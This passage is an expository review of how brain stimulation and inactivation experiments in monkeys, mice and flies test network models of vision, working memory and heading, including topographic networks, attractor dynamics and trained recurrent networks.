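where f is the number of pulses per second and γ is the activity that each of them adds. The normal firing rate r_base is 30 spikes per second, and r_max is a ceiling of 200. The effect fades with distance at a rate set by λ, which grows with the current. As printed, the formula adds 30 spikes per second at the electrode even when the pulse rate is close to zero, so it makes sense only for rapid pulses.

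Suppose f is 300, as in the monkey experiments of Mehrer and colleagues, and take γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 mm for illustration. The first factor is 30 + 150 = 180, below the ceiling. A unit 0.5 mm from the electrode gains 180 × e⁻¹, or about 66 spikes per second, and a unit 2 mm away gains 180 × e⁻⁴, or about 3.

In this example, the network reports a face whenever its ten face units are more active in total than its ten house units. If all the face units are 0.5 mm from the electrode and all the house units are 2 mm away, stimulation favors "face" by 63 spikes per second per unit. If the connections between units stay the same but half of each group is at each distance, both groups gain about 35 spikes per second per unit on average, and stimulation favors neither answer.

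### The monkey experiments behind the benchmarks

*Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects of Direct IT Cortical Interventions* (Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a topographic network reproduces the results of earlier experiments in monkeys, using five benchmarks drawn from four studies.

The oldest of these is by Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*. Two macaques saw a noisy picture for 54 milliseconds and looked at one of two targets to report whether it showed a face. The researchers had already recorded at each site to find out how strongly its neurons preferred faces. On randomly chosen trials they stimulated the site for 50 milliseconds. They measured the effect by fitting the curve

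P("face") = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx + cS))

where x is the strength of the image (positive for faces, negative for other objects) and S is 1 on stimulated trials and 0 on the rest. Stimulation then has the same effect as raising x by c/b. If b is 0.05 and c is 0.5, for example, it is worth ten percentage points of extra face signal.

Stimulation shifted choices toward "face" at 19 of 31 face-selective sites and at only one of the other 55. It never shifted them significantly the other way. The shift was larger at sites with a stronger preference for faces (r = 0.64 for stimulation 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared) and at sites whose neighbors also preferred faces. Stimulation in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach IT, showed no such relationship.

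In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) stimulated face patches while monkeys judged whether two faces belonged to the same individual. The stimulation strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces, provided the electrode was in the center of a patch. It also affected their perception of some other objects, including apples and cartoon houses, but not of many others.

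The other two studies suppressed neurons. In *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015) suppressed clusters of face neurons with light in some experiments and with the drug muscimol in others, and found that these clusters help monkeys tell male from female faces. The study supplied a benchmark for each method.

In *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT*, Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) injected muscimol at 25 sites in two monkeys, each time silencing a region about 2.5 mm across. The monkeys then had to tell apart pairs of ordinary objects, such as a chair and a dog, or a dog and a bear. Accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points on average, but the loss varied between pairs. Rajalingham and DiCarlo used half of the trials to find the pair that each site affected most, and the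 other half to measure the deficit. d′, a measure of how reliably the monkeys told two objects apart, fell by 0.44 for the most affected pair and by a non-significant 0.06 for the least affected. Rajalingham and DiCarlo estimated that a typical site affected about a quarter of the pairs.

Which object pairs were affected also depended on the injection site. Injections less than a millimeter apart produced almost the same pattern of deficits (a noise-corrected correlation of 0.92), and the patterns became less similar as the distance grew. At 11 sites, the researchers had recorded from nearby neurons, and the deficits tended to be largest for pairs that these neurons distinguished well. The strength of the neurons' responses to the objects did not predict the deficits.

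### Five out of five

Schrimpf and colleagues wrote one perturbation module for each kind of intervention and set its constants from measurements of neurons alone, without fitting anything to these behavioral results. The topographic network reproduced the main finding in all five benchmarks, while a network with a random layout did so in only one.

Passing all five benchmarks without any fitting is a good result, but the benchmarks are lenient because each tests only whether the network shows a study's central qualitative effect. The comparison also covers only objects on the side of the visual field opposite the affected hemisphere, although Rajalingham and DiCarlo found a smaller but significant deficit on the same side. A stricter benchmark would score the network on the full pattern of deficits at all 25 sites. In *Selective behavioral deficits from focal inactivation of primate inferior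 temporal (IT) cortex*, Rajalingham, Lee and DiCarlo (2018) had already proposed these deficits as a quantitative constraint on models.

The failure of the random layout is also less informative than it looks, because most of the monkey findings concern local interventions with selective effects, which a scattered layout can hardly produce. In the example with face and house units, scattering the units removed the effect of stimulation without changing any connections.

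### Choosing electrodes with a network

All these monkey results were known before Schrimpf and colleagues ran their network. Mehrer and colleagues used a topographic network to choose new experiments in two macaques, each with several grids of electrodes in IT. They proceeded in three steps:

1. A few days before each experiment, the monkey looked at 4,000 computer-generated images while they recorded from its IT. They compared 43 trained networks with the recordings and kept the best match. Then they slid a simulated grid of 64 electrodes across the network's sheet until its responses best matched those of the real grid, which gave every real electrode a partner in the network.
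2. For each electrode, they used an image generator to make series of seven images that should move the activity at that electrode from low to high and leave the other electrodes unchanged.
3. They simulated the monkey's task in the network, with and without stimulation, and picked the electrodes and image series with the largest predicted effects.

On each trial, the monkey saw one image from the series for a fifth of a second, then chose which of the two end images looked more like it. On a random half of trials, a current of 50 microamperes ran through the electrode while IT was responding to the first image. For the network, the deepest layer's activity, stimulated or not, was compared with its activity for each end image, and the more similar end image counted as the choice. For both monkey and network, the effect of stimulation was measured by how far it raised the curve that relates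 choices to position in the series.

In the first experiment, electrodes with larger predicted shifts tended to produce larger shifts in the monkeys. The correlation was 0.58 in the first monkey (95 percent interval 0.20 to 0.89) and 0.53 in the other (0.16 to 0.85). These estimates are imprecise because there were so few electrodes (13 in the first monkey). The network usually overestimated the effect. Averaged over electrodes, the monkeys' shift was not significantly above zero, so the current did not reliably push choices in the intended direction.

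The second experiment used nine electrodes in the first monkey only, because the signal from the other monkey's implant had deteriorated. This time the average shift was significantly above zero (p = 0.043), but the network no longer predicted which electrodes would have the larger effects. Mehrer and colleagues gave the correlation as 0.09 (p = 0.8) in the 2025 preprint, but wrote only that p was above 0.05 in the 2026 conference version. A correlation of 0.09 from nine electrodes has a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.7 by the standard formula, so the second experiment adds very little support to the first but does not contradict it.

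Mehrer and colleagues attribute the weak correlation mainly to the aging implant. Between the two experiments, 72 percent of its 1,024 channels became significantly less reliable. However, a regression fitted to the earlier recordings predicted the later ones as well as one fitted to the later recordings, so the relationship between network and cortex had not changed.

A more serious gap is that nobody tested randomly chosen electrodes paired with randomly chosen image series. The researchers used the monkey's own recordings to make each series, which ran from images that weakly excite the neurons at a given electrode to images that strongly excite them. Stimulating those neurons might well shift choices along the series at almost any electrode, in which case the average shift in the second experiment would not depend on the network. The correlation in the first experiment is better evidence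 for the network because it concerns differences between electrodes. But Afraz, Kiani and Esteky had already found larger effects at more selective sites, so predictions from each site's selectivity alone would be a useful baseline. Surgeons have since removed the implants from both monkeys, so these controls will need new animals.

The conference version also compares the topographic networks with an otherwise identical network trained without the spatial loss. In the first monkey, this network predicted recorded activity about as well as the topographic ones, explaining 27 percent of the variance in the first experiment's recordings and 19 percent in the second's. Comparing activity therefore gives little reason to prefer a network with a map, but only a network with a map can be used to choose where to put the electrode.

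### What the stimulated animal sees

A shift in choices does not show what the monkey experienced, but people can describe their experience. Mehrer and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Schalk and colleagues on a 26-year-old epilepsy patient with 188 electrodes on the surface of the brain. When a face-selective region was stimulated, the patient saw illusory faces on top of whatever object was in view. Stimulating color-selective sites made the patient see rainbows.

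Mehrer and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their network by converting its activity during stimulation into pictures. When they stimulated a cluster of face units, a cat's tail became a second face and a piece of fruit became a human face. These pictures resemble the patient's report, but they come from simulated currents of up to 1,000 microamperes, 20 times what the monkeys received. They also depend on an image generator that tends to turn any input into a recognizable object.

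Shahbazi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, found a way to get a picture of what a monkey experiences during brain stimulation. They made neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two macaques sensitive to light and implanted an array of small LEDs, each of which excites about a cubic millimeter of tissue. The monkeys learned to report whether an LED had been on. In every trial, the picture on the screen changed for 150 milliseconds, and in half of the trials an LED came on at the same moment. The monkeys soon learned to ignore the changes on the screen and mistook only about 3 to 6 percent of them for stimulation.

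The researchers then searched for changes that would fool the monkeys. One program altered the picture at random. Another kept the alterations that the monkeys most often mistook for stimulation and had the first program produce variants of them. After several rounds, the monkeys reported stimulation on about 70 percent of the trials that showed the winning image with the LED off, even though they missed a reward each time they were wrong. That figure is probably a little high, because the search stopped when an image passed 60 percent. But when Shahbazi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with the same picture and LED, they got a similar image in both monkeys. Brighter light also led to winning images that differed more from the original.

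The winning images for a given LED did not all share a feature, which they should have if each site in IT stood for one feature. An object-recognition program compared the winning images with the originals to identify the objects that had been added. Objects added by the same LED overlapped by 0 percent in one monkey and 7 percent in the other, and objects added by different LEDs overlapped about as much. The effect of exciting a site therefore depends heavily on what the animal is looking at.

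This seems to conflict with the experience of the patient who saw faces on every object. Neurons in a face patch may be unusually uniform in what they respond to, whereas Shahbazi and colleagues could not record from the tissue under their LEDs and did not know what it responded to most strongly. The patient's electrodes may also have excited much more tissue than the LEDs did.

Monkeys are worst at detecting stimulation when the screen is blank. Karami, Dinh and colleagues (2026), in *How does the macaque brain detect optogenetic perturbation of inferotemporal neurons?*, considered two explanations. IT might damp the extra activity when it is otherwise quiet, or the activity might arise as usual but be too weak for later stages to detect. They stimulated and recorded at the same place in one monkey. Light increased firing by a similar amount with and without an image, which counts against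 damping. But stimulation was still harder to detect without an image, with a true positive rate of 74 percent, compared with 92 percent when an image was shown. Karami and colleagues conclude that later stages apply a threshold. They inferred this threshold without any reports from the monkey, which only had to look at the screen.

The similar increase in firing supports the perturbation module, which adds the same activity whatever the image. The support is indirect because the module models electrical current and this experiment used light.

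### When choices do not follow the site's preference

In the benchmark studies, exciting face neurons mostly affected judgments about faces. Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, expected that stimulating a patch that prefers bodies would likewise mostly affect judgments about bodies. As expected, when their two macaques had to decide whether a noisy picture showed an animal or an object, stimulation produced more "animal" answers. But it also produced more "face" answers when the choice was between faces and objects, and more "house" answers in the one monkey that compared houses with objects.

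One possible reason was that the monkeys gave all three of these answers by looking up, so Kumar and colleagues trained them on a task with four categories and a separate target for each. Stimulation now made one monkey choose "animal" more often and the other less often. The animal target was on the left for one monkey and on the right for the other, and stimulation made both monkeys choose the target on the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere more often. When the researchers swapped the sides in the choice between animals and objects, the monkey that had avoided "animal" began to favor it.

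The side the target was on explains only part of the effect, though. In the choice between animals and houses, stimulation had no effect on either monkey before the swap. After the swap it made both choose "animal" more often, although the animal target was still on opposite sides for the two monkeys. Stimulating sites outside the patch had no effect in the one monkey tested there, even though neurons throughout IT favor the opposite side of the visual field. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the task and the position of the targets as well as on what the stimulated neurons prefer. They also note that Afraz, Kiani and Esteky tested only faces against other objects, so the effect found in that study may be less specific to faces than it seems.

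### How much of this is the map

The experiments do test one simple high-level model. In this model, the evidence that the picture belongs to some category is a variable that depends on the image and determines the choice. Stimulating or suppressing the right cells changes this variable. The alignment map pairs places in IT with places on the network's sheet, so the interventions on monkey and network are matched as closely as the map allows. The effect can go in the right direction in both only if activity in face cells counts as evidence for a face in both.

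Almost any network that can recognize faces will do that once its units are in the right places. The model doesn't specify how either system computes the evidence from the image. Mehrer and colleagues wrote the comparison rule that turns the evidence into a choice themselves, so training determines only the units' preferences and arrangement. The results so far are therefore mainly evidence for a shared map of which cells lie near each other, and only weak evidence for a shared computation.

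The body-patch results suggest that even the simple model is incomplete. The network's comparison rule has no variable for target location, so it predicts the same shift wherever the targets appear. In one monkey, the shift reversed when the targets switched places.

To separate the effect of the computation from that of the map, an experimenter could train several networks with the same spatial loss but different tasks or architectures, fit each to the same monkey, and compare their predictions for the same electrodes. If all of them predicted equally well, their accuracy would come mostly from the map.

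The images that monkeys mistook for stimulation in the experiments of Shahbazi and colleagues would make an even harder test. For any picture and stimulated site, one can search for the altered picture that brings a topographic network's deepest layer closest to its stimulated state. This picture should resemble the one that fooled the monkey. The images that fooled a monkey for a single LED had so little in common that knowing what the cells under it prefer would not be enough to predict them. Researchers would first need to record from the stimulated tissue to find the matching place in the network, and the LED arrays cannot record.

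## Replacing a felt vibration with electrical pulses in monkey cortex

Current in a face patch makes a monkey more likely to answer "face", but nobody can say in advance how much evidence it adds. In experiments on touch, researchers can choose the value beforehand, because vibrations and trains of electrical pulses both have a frequency. Ranulfo Romo and colleagues used this in 1998 and 2000. Their experiments are among the closest that brain research has come to an interchange intervention, because they insert a chosen value instead of removing a signal.

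### Pulses in place of a vibration

A probe vibrates against a monkey's fingertip at one frequency, f1, then pauses and vibrates at a different frequency, f2. The monkey reports whether f2 was higher or lower than f1. Both frequencies are roughly between 5 and 50 Hz, which people feel as flutter. Some neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, fire a burst of spikes on each cycle of the vibration. These neurons carry information about the frequency, but the monkey might still rely on something else to compare the vibrations.

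To find out, Romo and colleagues placed electrodes among such neurons in area 3b, one of the four parts of touch cortex. In the 1998 experiment, they replaced the second vibration with pulses of current at the frequency they wanted the monkey to feel. The monkeys compared the pulses with the remembered vibration about as accurately as they compared two real vibrations. They could not succeed by judging the second frequency alone, because both frequencies changed from trial to trial. For example, the correct answer for 26 Hz would be "higher" after 20 Hz but "lower" after 30 Hz.

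In the 2000 experiments, researchers also used electrical pulses to replace the first vibration, or both. Bensmaia reports in *Biological and bionic hands* (2015) that the monkeys performed comparably when the whole task used pulses instead of vibrations. They therefore held one artificial value in memory and compared it with another.

Bensmaia takes these results to show that the rhythm of the bursts carries the frequency. This is doubtful because in one of the 1998 controls, Romo and colleagues used irregular pulses with the same average frequency, and the monkeys did almost equally well. A half-second train at 20 Hz has ten pulses, whether they come every 50 milliseconds or at uneven intervals. An alignment map based on bursts per second gives both trains the value 20, but a map based on the interval between bursts gives the irregular train no single value. The control therefore favors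 the map based on bursts per second. It doesn't show that the monkeys judged frequency itself, because a faster train of the same length also contains more pulses and delivers more current.

The pulses do not recreate the natural pattern of activity. Bensmaia calls microstimulation a blunt tool because it makes neurons fire in unnaturally close synchrony and excites several types of neuron, some of them far from the electrode. An interchange intervention on a network copies the exact activity from another run, whereas the pulses match only the value that the activity represents. That is enough to test a high-level model, as long as the side effects don't influence the monkey's answer.

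Training could also have taught the animals what the pulses meant. In several early studies of artificial touch, animals learned to respond to largely arbitrary pulse patterns. This shows that they could tell the patterns apart, but not that the pulses set a variable the animals already used.

Bensmaia and colleagues dealt with this problem in a similar task, in which monkeys felt two pokes on the hand and reported whether the second was to the left or right of the first. The researchers then implanted electrodes and found the patch of skin where touch most strongly excited the neurons at each one. On some trials, they replaced one of the pokes with pulses through an electrode whose patch was in the same place. A poke on the middle finger followed by pulses at an index-finger electrode should produce the same answer as a poke on the middle finger followed by one on the index finger.

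It usually did, and when the electrodes were in area 3b, the monkeys were nearly as accurate as with two real pokes. They did about as well on the first day as they did later. The researchers mixed these trials with ordinary ones and used many combinations of electrodes and locations, so the monkeys had little chance to learn a separate response to each electrode.

### The value in memory

The obvious high-level model of the vibration task has four variables:

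- s₁ is the frequency that touch cortex signals during the first stimulus.
- m is the stored frequency, which takes its value from s₁ and keeps it through the delay.
- s₂ is the frequency that touch cortex signals during the second stimulus.
- The answer c is "higher" if s₂ − m is positive and "lower" if it is negative.

In a trial with f1 = 20 Hz and f2 = 26 Hz, there are two ways to make the animal answer as if f1 had been 30 Hz.

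| | s₁ | m | s₂ | s₂ − m | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 20 | 20 | 26 | +6 | higher |
| 30 Hz pulses replace the first vibration | 30 | 30 | 26 | −4 | lower |
| m changes to 30 during the delay | 20 | 30 | 26 | −4 | lower |

The answer reverses in both cases, but only the last row is an intervention on the memory. With pulses in touch cortex, the experimenter sets s₁, and the brain still works out m from s₁ in its usual way. The pulses act like a different vibration that arrives by another route, so any system that does the task correctly and reads its input from touch cortex will pass this test, however it stores the frequency.

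The experiments still show more than a designed stimulus could, because the current bypasses the skin and the nerves. The monkeys' success therefore shows that activity starting in touch cortex is enough for the comparison. The finger is also still while the pulses arrive, so they don't compete with a vibration.

Only an intervention on the memory can show which neurons hold the value the monkey uses. Brody, Hernández and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex during this task and found neurons that kept firing through the delay, at rates that rose or fell steadily with f1. These neurons are good candidates for m. But suppose the brain keeps two copies of f1, one in these neurons and one elsewhere, and compares f2 only with the other copy. The recordings would be the same whichever copy the monkey used. Pulses at 30 Hz in touch cortex would change both copies and reverse the answer,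 but changing only the prefrontal copy from 20 to 30 would leave the answer at "higher".

### Three networks that remember differently

Even if the prefrontal neurons hold the value, they could do so in several ways. Machens, Romo and Brody, in *Flexible Control of Mutual Inhibition* (2005), proposed a network that takes in the first frequency, holds it and compares it with the second, all with the same connections. A stripped-down version with two neurons, x and y, that inhibit each other shows how the holding works:

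τ dx/dt = −x − wy + b

τ dy/dt = −y − wx + b

Here w is the strength of the inhibition, b is a constant input and τ sets how fast the neurons respond. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

τ d(x − y)/dt = (w − 1)(x − y)

If w is exactly 1, the difference between the two neurons never changes, so it can store 20, 30 or any frequency in between. The states the network can hold form a continuous line, called a line attractor. If w is above 1, the difference grows until one neuron silences the other, which can turn a comparison into a choice.

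However, w has to be almost exactly right. With τ = 0.1 seconds and w = 0.95, only 22 percent of the difference remains after three seconds. Drover (2014), in *Timing over Tuning*, raised this objection and added that the firing rates recorded in this task change too much during the delay to fit a fixed point. In Drover's alternative, the network holds the frequency while its cells' firing varies, and the connections need much less precise tuning.

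*From fixed points to chaos* (Barak et al., 2013) compared three networks on the vibration task. The first has a line attractor. The second has fixed random connections and produces chaotic activity, and training adjusts only its readout, the weights that turn activity into an answer. The third starts out random, but training adjusts the connections between its units as well as the readout.

All three networks can do the task. The random network matched some features of the prefrontal recordings surprisingly well, and the trained network matched the recordings better, but none of the three matched every feature. Barak and colleagues suggested that the prefrontal cortex may start out random with respect to a new task and become more organized as the animal practices.

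Cueva, Marcos and colleagues (2018), in *Delay activity dynamics*, tried to separate much the same three kinds of network using only recordings. They used data from four experiments in monkeys, including prefrontal recordings from the vibration task with delays of three and six seconds. They tested how well a classifier could tell from the neurons' activity how much of the delay had passed. At a fixed point, activity stays the same apart from noise, so the classifier should fail. In a chaotic network whose path repeats from trial to trial, activity differs from moment to moment, so the classifier should succeed.

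The prefrontal recordings fell in between. The classifier could distinguish moments more than a second apart but was close to chance for moments within the same half second. Cueva and colleagues also counted how many dimensions the activity moved through as the delay went on. This number keeps growing in the chaotic network but stayed low in all four datasets. Much of the change over time came from neurons whose firing slowly ramped up or down. Networks trained on the tasks behaved similarly, while simple attractor networks and fast-changing random networks did not.

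This is a good use of activity to exclude models, but more than one candidate remains. A network could hold f1 on a line attractor while a separate signal ramps up, and the classifier could read the time from the ramp. Training also does not always produce the same mechanism. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes networks whose activity follows a closed loop during the delay, and the contents of memory determine which loop. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) trained networks on a version of the frequency comparison and, as its title indicates, attributes their memory to temporary oscillations.

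A network fitted to the recordings may have attractors that the brain circuit lacks. This has happened in simulations where networks were fitted to only some of the neurons in a memory circuit.

### Swaps during the delay

Interventions during the delay could distinguish these mechanisms, but not every swap would. If an experimenter replaces a network's whole state one second into a 20 Hz trial with its state one second into a 30 Hz trial, the network then continues the 30 Hz trial. With f2 at 26 Hz, all three networks should output "lower".

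The networks should differ when the swap moves a state to another time or changes only part of it. The table shows predictions from their dynamics for the same trial, with f1 = 20 and f2 = 26. Nobody appears to have run this set of swaps on the three published networks.

| Change during the delay | Line attractor | Random network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state from a 30 Hz trial, taken at the same moment | "lower" | "lower" | "lower" |
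| Whole state from a 30 Hz trial, taken one second earlier | "lower" | unreliable | probably "lower" |
| Only the part that encodes f1, moved from 20 to 30 | "lower" | unreliable | "lower" if the code at that moment is known |
| A small push unrelated to f1 | dies out | grows | depends on the mechanism |

In a line attractor, a state that represents 30 Hz does so throughout the delay. The random network's readout learned to decode states at particular times, so it may decode a state that is a second behind differently. The lag should affect the trained network less if its activity drifts slowly, as in the networks of Cueva and colleagues, who found that slow ramps allow a computation learned at one time to work at another.

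The last row follows from the two-neuron equations. With w = 1, raising x by one unit and lowering y by one changes the stored difference permanently. Raising both by one doesn't change the difference, and the disturbance shrinks to 14 percent within a tenth of a second. A chaotic network amplifies almost any disturbance. If small differences double every 200 milliseconds, they are 32 times as large after one second. Researchers have found ways to make such networks more stable, so that they would return to their original path after a small disturbance. In a network whose activity follows a loop, a push along the loop would leave the activity permanently ahead or behind, so the effect of a push should depend on its direction and timing.

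An animal does not give the same answer every time, so the experiment would have to predict probabilities. The simplest assumption is

P("higher") = 1 / (1 + e^−k(s₂ − m))

where k measures how sharply the animal discriminates. With k = 0.4, it answers "higher" on 92 percent of ordinary trials with 20 and 26 Hz. Changing m to 30 should reduce this to 17 percent. More generally, raising m by 10 Hz should have exactly the same effect as lowering f2 by 10 Hz. An experimenter could check this across many values, which would be far more convincing than a single reversed answer.

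The experiment would need two controls. The first writes in the value that the memory already holds, which should change nothing. If accuracy falls, the stimulation itself disrupts the memory. The second uses an f2 of 34 Hz. With m at 30, the difference is still positive, so the animal should still answer "higher" more often than not. If the stimulation merely biases the animal toward one response, as in the body-patch experiments of Kumar and colleagues, it would push the animal toward "lower" as much as it does when f2 is 26.

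The experimenter could use recordings from real 30 Hz trials, taken at the same point in the delay, to choose the state to write in, much as Grant's method uses recorded states to build a penalty. Writing in that state would require raising the activity of some prefrontal neurons and lowering that of others, which a single electrode cannot do.

No experiment appears to have written a chosen frequency into a monkey's memory during the delay. The nearest results come from mice that had to remember which way to lick. In 2021, Kayvon Daie, Karel Svoboda and Shaul Druckmann reported using light to excite groups of fewer than ten neurons in the frontal cortex while the mice waited. The stimulation altered neural activity for seconds and biased the mice's choices in a way that could be predicted from what the stimulated neurons normally signalled. This is close to writing a value into memory, but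 the memory had only two possible values, left and right, and the stimulation only shifted the odds between them.

Hidehiko Inagaki and colleagues had disturbed activity in the same part of the mouse brain in 2019. The activity then tended to settle into one of two end states, which predicted the direction of the lick. A memory with two stable points would behave this way, whereas activity in a line attractor would stay wherever the disturbance left it. But the mice only had to remember one of two planned movements, so the result is little evidence of how a monkey remembers a frequency.

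In a matched test of memory, Piet, Erlich and colleagues (2017) modelled experiments in which a drug silenced part of the frontal cortex of rats making perceptual decisions (*Rat Prefrontal Cortex Inactivations during Decision Making Are Explained by Bistable Attractor Dynamics*). Their two-node networks could be set to add up evidence, sort it into categories or remember a decision. Silencing had biased the rats toward one side by the same amount whatever the stimulus, and only the memory version reproduced this. Few other tests compare rival roles for a brain area under the same intervention. However, because silencing removes a signal, this test cannot show whether the area would accept a different remembered value and pass it on.

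### Activating the cells for another place

Experimenters have come closer to setting an internal variable in the hippocampus, a region that many animals need for navigation. Its place cells each fire when the animal is at a particular location. In *Targeted activation of hippocampal place cells drives memory-guided spatial behavior*, Nick Robinson and colleagues (2020) had mice run through a virtual corridor and lick for a reward at one location. They recorded the place cells with a microscope, identified those that fired at the rewarded location, and used light to activate them while the mouse was somewhere else. The mice tended to lick as if they had reached the reward.

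A simple high-level model has a variable L for the mouse's location, which depends on what the mouse sees and how far it has run. The mouse licks when L is the rewarded location. Activating the chosen cells should then set L to that location and produce licking, even though the scene on the screen has not changed. Unlike the pulses in touch cortex, this intervention acts many steps away from the senses, on a variable that the brain has to infer.

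But the light reached only a small number of cells, and the screen still showed the true location. The stimulation therefore competed with L's usual causes instead of cutting them off, which may be why it only biased the mice.

The cells might also signal that a reward is near, or trigger licking more directly, without representing a location. Moving the reward could test this. If the cells represent the old location, activating them should no longer make a mouse lick once it has learned the new reward location, whereas it should still lick if they signal reward or trigger licking. This test only works if the cells keep their preferred locations, and place cells sometimes change theirs when the task changes.

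No one appears to have run a matching experiment on a network, though it would be fairly easy. One could train a recurrent network on the same corridor, record its hidden activity at the rewarded location, and insert part of that activity while the network is elsewhere in the corridor. Varying how much of the activity is replaced would show whether a small share of the units can outweigh the scene, as a small share of the cells sometimes did in the mice.

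## Moving the heading signal in flies and in ring-shaped network models

In the place-cell experiment, the artificial signal had to compete with a real one. In fruit flies, researchers have completely replaced the internal value for the direction the fly is facing, and the new value remained after they switched off the light. In the 1990s, theorists had proposed a simple model of how a circuit could store a direction, long before anyone could test it this way.

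### How a ring of cells stores a direction

The model is called a ring attractor. Its cells can be pictured in a circle, ordered by the direction they prefer, so that the cell for north sits between those for northeast and northwest. Each cell excites its neighbors, and the active cells together inhibit the whole ring. A few adjacent cells can then keep each other active while they silence the rest. This produces a single bump of activity whose position gives the heading. The bump can rest anywhere on the circle, just as activity in a line attractor can rest anywhere along the line.

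Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, use a rate equation of this kind, where fₙ is the firing rate of cell n:

τ dfₙ/dt = −fₙ + [αfₙ + D(fₙ₋₁ + fₙ₊₁ − 2fₙ) − βS + 1 + Iₙ]₊

The plus sign after the bracket means that negative totals count as zero. Each cell excites itself with strength α, and D spreads activity to the cell's two neighbors. S is the total activity of the ring, and β sets how strongly this total inhibits every cell. The 1 is a constant input, and Iₙ is any extra input, such as an experimenter's light.

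A two-cell example shows what happens when a second location receives input. The cells are on opposite sides of the ring, their neighbors are ignored (D = 0), and α and β are both 2. If only the first cell is active, its rate settles at 1. The total for the second cell is then 1 − 2 = −1, so it stays silent. An extra input of 0.5 to the second cell leaves its total negative, so nothing changes. With an extra input of 1.5, the second cell starts to fire and adds to the inhibition of the first. The first cell soon falls silent, and the second settles at 2.5. When the extra input stops, the second cell drops to 1 and stays there.

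The full ring behaves similarly, except that a weak input can sustain a small second bump for as long as the input lasts. A strong input erases the old bump and leaves one of normal size in the new place.

The ring also needs cells that move the bump when the animal turns. In the version described in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), two other groups of cells each receive a copy of the bump. One group sends it back shifted slightly to the left, and the other to the right. During a right turn, the group that shifts it right is more active, so the bump moves right. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes how turning signals from a separate group of neurons move the fly's bump in darkness.

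The matching high-level model stores one variable, the heading θ, and has one rule, which adds each turn to θ. If an experimenter sets θ to a new value, θ should keep that value until the next turn, which should then be added to it.

### Setting the bump in a living fly

The fly's compass neurons (E-PG neurons) send branches into a doughnut-shaped structure in the center of the brain, where each neuron fills one wedge. Kim and colleagues imaged these neurons while tethered flies flew in place in front of a curved screen. A single bump of activity followed the fly's heading relative to the scene and persisted when the screen went dark.

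In 13 flies, they then used optogenetics to create a bump at one of eight chosen places on the ring. The screen went dark as the laser came on, so no scene competed with the artificial signal. As the new bump formed, the old one faded away. When the laser stopped after about a second, the new bump shrank to its natural size and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly away. In flies without the light-sensitive protein, the laser had no such effect.

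This result counts against models in which the compass neurons only display a heading stored elsewhere. If the brain kept separate totals of left and right turns, and the compass neurons showed the difference, the laser would not have changed either total. The old bump should then have returned when the laser stopped.

Kim and colleagues also asked why there is only ever one bump. A strong bump might block the sensory signals that could start another, or the compass neurons might suppress each other. In ten flies, the researchers lit two places at once, one at a fixed power and the other at increasing power. Once the increasing power passed some threshold, the second bump always suppressed the first, as expected if the neurons suppress each other.

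Three kinds of circuit with mutual suppression remained. In a winner-take-all circuit, every cell inhibits all the others equally, including its neighbors. In a "global" ring, the connection between two cells varies with the angle between them, following a cosine curve. In a "local" ring, only near neighbors excite each other, and inhibition is the same everywhere.

| | Bump in darkness after the laser stops | Light needed to make it jump 180° rather than 90° |
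|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | may vanish or jump to a distant place | the same |
| Global ring | drifts gradually | more |
| Local ring | drifts gradually | the same |
| Flies | usually drifted gradually | no significant difference |

The gradual drift is good evidence against the winner-take-all circuit. The case against the global ring is weaker, because a non-significant difference in ten flies (p = 0.10) does not show that the two amounts are equal. However, the light needed was less than the global ring requires and close to what the local ring predicts. Kim and colleagues also tested how the bump responds when a bar on the screen suddenly moves. The global ring could reproduce those results under some assumptions.

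Vivek Jayaraman, who led the fly research, called the fly's heading circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017). The evidence for mammals is less direct. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, nobody has yet been able to measure how their heading cells connect to each other.

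The fly experiments provide less evidence about behavior. If the bump guides steering, a fly that is keeping a bar in view should turn to correct for a bump that has moved. Moving the bump made flies turn more than usual, over 47 trials in ten flies, but Kim and colleagues report only that the turns varied more when the bump had moved farther. They also could not test whether later turns move an artificial bump from its new position, because in tethered flight the bump seldom followed the fly's turns in the dark. It does follow them in walking flies, which would suit that test better.

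### A network trained to keep track of turning

In hand-built ring models, the designer wires in the ring. In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system*, Cueva, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead started with 100 randomly connected units. The network received a starting direction and then the turning speed at each moment. They trained it to output sin θ and cos θ, where θ is the current direction, and penalized high activity.

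After training, 88 units were active, and most of them resembled cells in the fly. Compass units responded to direction but hardly to turning. Shifter units responded to both, with one group for clockwise turns and another for counterclockwise turns. Compass units excited others with similar preferred directions and inhibited those with opposite ones. Each group of Shifters excited Compass units whose preferred directions were slightly farther around in the direction of that group's turns.

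Cueva and colleagues then set some of the connections to zero while the network held a fixed direction. The bump dissolved when they removed the connections from the Compass units. It rotated counterclockwise when they removed those from the clockwise Shifters, because the two groups of Shifters normally push against each other. It stayed in place when they removed those from both groups. Removing the clockwise Shifters' connections during clockwise turns badly impaired the network's tracking. This agrees with a 2017 experiment by Jonathan Green and colleagues, in which inhibiting shifter neurons impaired the fly's ability to update its heading.

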